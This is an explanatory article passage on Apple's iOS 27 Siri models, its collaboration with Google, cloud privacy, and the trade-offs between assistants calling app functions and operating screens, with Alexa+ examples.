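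In June 2026, Apple announced a rebuilt Siri for its iOS 27 phone software, with a public release planned for the autumn. Apple described five models behind its new AI features:

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, 3 billion parameters | On the device | General text and images |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, 20 billion parameters | On Apple's most capable devices | Adds expressive voices and more accurate dictation |
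| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple chips in the cloud | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple chips in the cloud | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and agents that use tools |

The second model is too large for most phones' working memory. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, 20 billion parameters would take up 10 gigabytes. Apple therefore stores the full model in flash memory, where the phone also keeps photos and apps, and loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters needed for a request. Flash memory is too slow for the phone to change this selection at every token, so it chooses a set of weights for each prompt and updates it only occasionally. Apple calls these sets of weights "experts", but they are parts of one neural network, unlike Amazon's groups of outside services.

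Using fewer parameters also saves energy, since the computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, but Apple's description includes no battery figures. Apple's engineers set that number in advance for each kind of job, which is another human judgement built around a learned model.

On phones, a broader model has begun to replace narrow speech systems. Apple's graders rated the voice produced by AFM 3 Core Advanced at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the company's existing text-to-speech system. For dictation, they preferred the new model in 44.7% of comparisons and the old system in 17.6%. The new model used only 1 billion active parameters in both tests. Apple ran these tests on its own products, and the results do not show whether the new model would beat the best specialised speech system from another company.

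For some other jobs, Apple trains adapters to specialize a general model. Adapters are small sets of added weights, like the switchable ones in Sketchpad. Apple's cloud image model, for example, uses them for certain photo edits.

### Google's part in Siri

Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement in January 2026, and Apple says it built its models "in collaboration with Google". MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* explains that the cloud models are Apple's, refined with data from Google's most advanced models. Apple has said that iOS 27 does not directly use Google's Gemini apps, according to Android Central's *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini*. Some reports since the announcement have described the new Siri simply as running on Gemini.

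Apple and Google's collaboration may include distillation, which Waymo uses to fit its driving model into a car. MacTech's *Google confirms that Gemini will power the upcoming, more personalized version* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Google gave Apple full access to Gemini for this purpose. With that access, Apple could train a small model to copy Gemini's internal computations as well as its answers. Neither company has published enough detail to show how much of Siri's improvement comes from Gemini.

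Sending harder requests to the cloud creates a privacy problem that a model on the phone avoids. Apple says its cloud service never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple, and that the same guarantees apply on Google's computers. Amazon says users can review and delete what Alexa recorded. Apple could avoid the problem for many more requests if its phone model became good enough at using tools, but it currently assigns its most demanding agent work to its largest cloud model.

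### App functions or the screen

To book a table or order a taxi, an assistant has to use another company's software. It can call a function that the company provides, with inputs such as the date, time and number of guests, or it can read the screen and tap or type as a person would. Apple's App Intents and Android's AppFunctions let developers provide such functions on phones.

Alexa+ uses both methods. Amazon's *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025) describes a toolkit that connects a developer's existing APIs to the assistant. Not every company has an API for everything a customer may want, so Alexa+ can also go to a company's website and complete the task there.

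Calling a function should usually be faster and more reliable than operating a screen because it requires fewer decisions. Suppose that booking a table on a website takes ten actions, each with a 98% chance of being right. If a single mistake ruins the booking, about 82% of attempts succeed. At two seconds per action, each attempt takes 20 seconds. A function call that needs three decisions, each just as reliable, would succeed about 94% of the time. A good screen-using agent would notice and correct some of its mistakes, but that takes more steps.

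Amazon has published no success rates, step counts or costs for the two methods. The desktop experiment by Sun and colleagues tested only screen control, so it does not compare them either. A fair comparison would have one current model do the same tasks with both methods and record the time and cost of each, including failed attempts.

Functions do not prevent every error. When the Consumer Reports reviewer tried to order an Uber, Alexa+ got his home address and destination wrong, although it could state his home address correctly when asked. A wrong address is still a valid input, so Uber's software had no basis for rejecting it. In the later year-long test, Alexa+ added an unwanted item to a food order, and an attempt to book an electrician ended after ten minutes with advice to phone instead. Asking the user to confirm the details before placing an order would catch many such errors,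 though it would make ordering less convenient.

A company may also have commercial reasons not to provide functions. If customers order through an assistant, the company has less chance to show them its own offers. To persuade developers, Amazon claims in *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) that customers use Alexa two to three times as much as before. Customers may be using Alexa more because it is more useful, but interactions would also increase if people had to repeat failed commands. An agent that reads websites depends less on companies' cooperation, though a company can still block it or redesign a page in a way that causes it to make errors.

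Apple has an advantage here because it controls the phone's operating system. According to News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026), the new Siri indexes texts, emails, notes and calendar entries, so it can find the last day to cancel a hotel booking for a refund. But the first test version would not answer questions about physical activity, even though it had access to Apple's Health app. Amazon lacks this control over most customers' phones, so people who want Alexa+ to know about a school event may have to email it the document.
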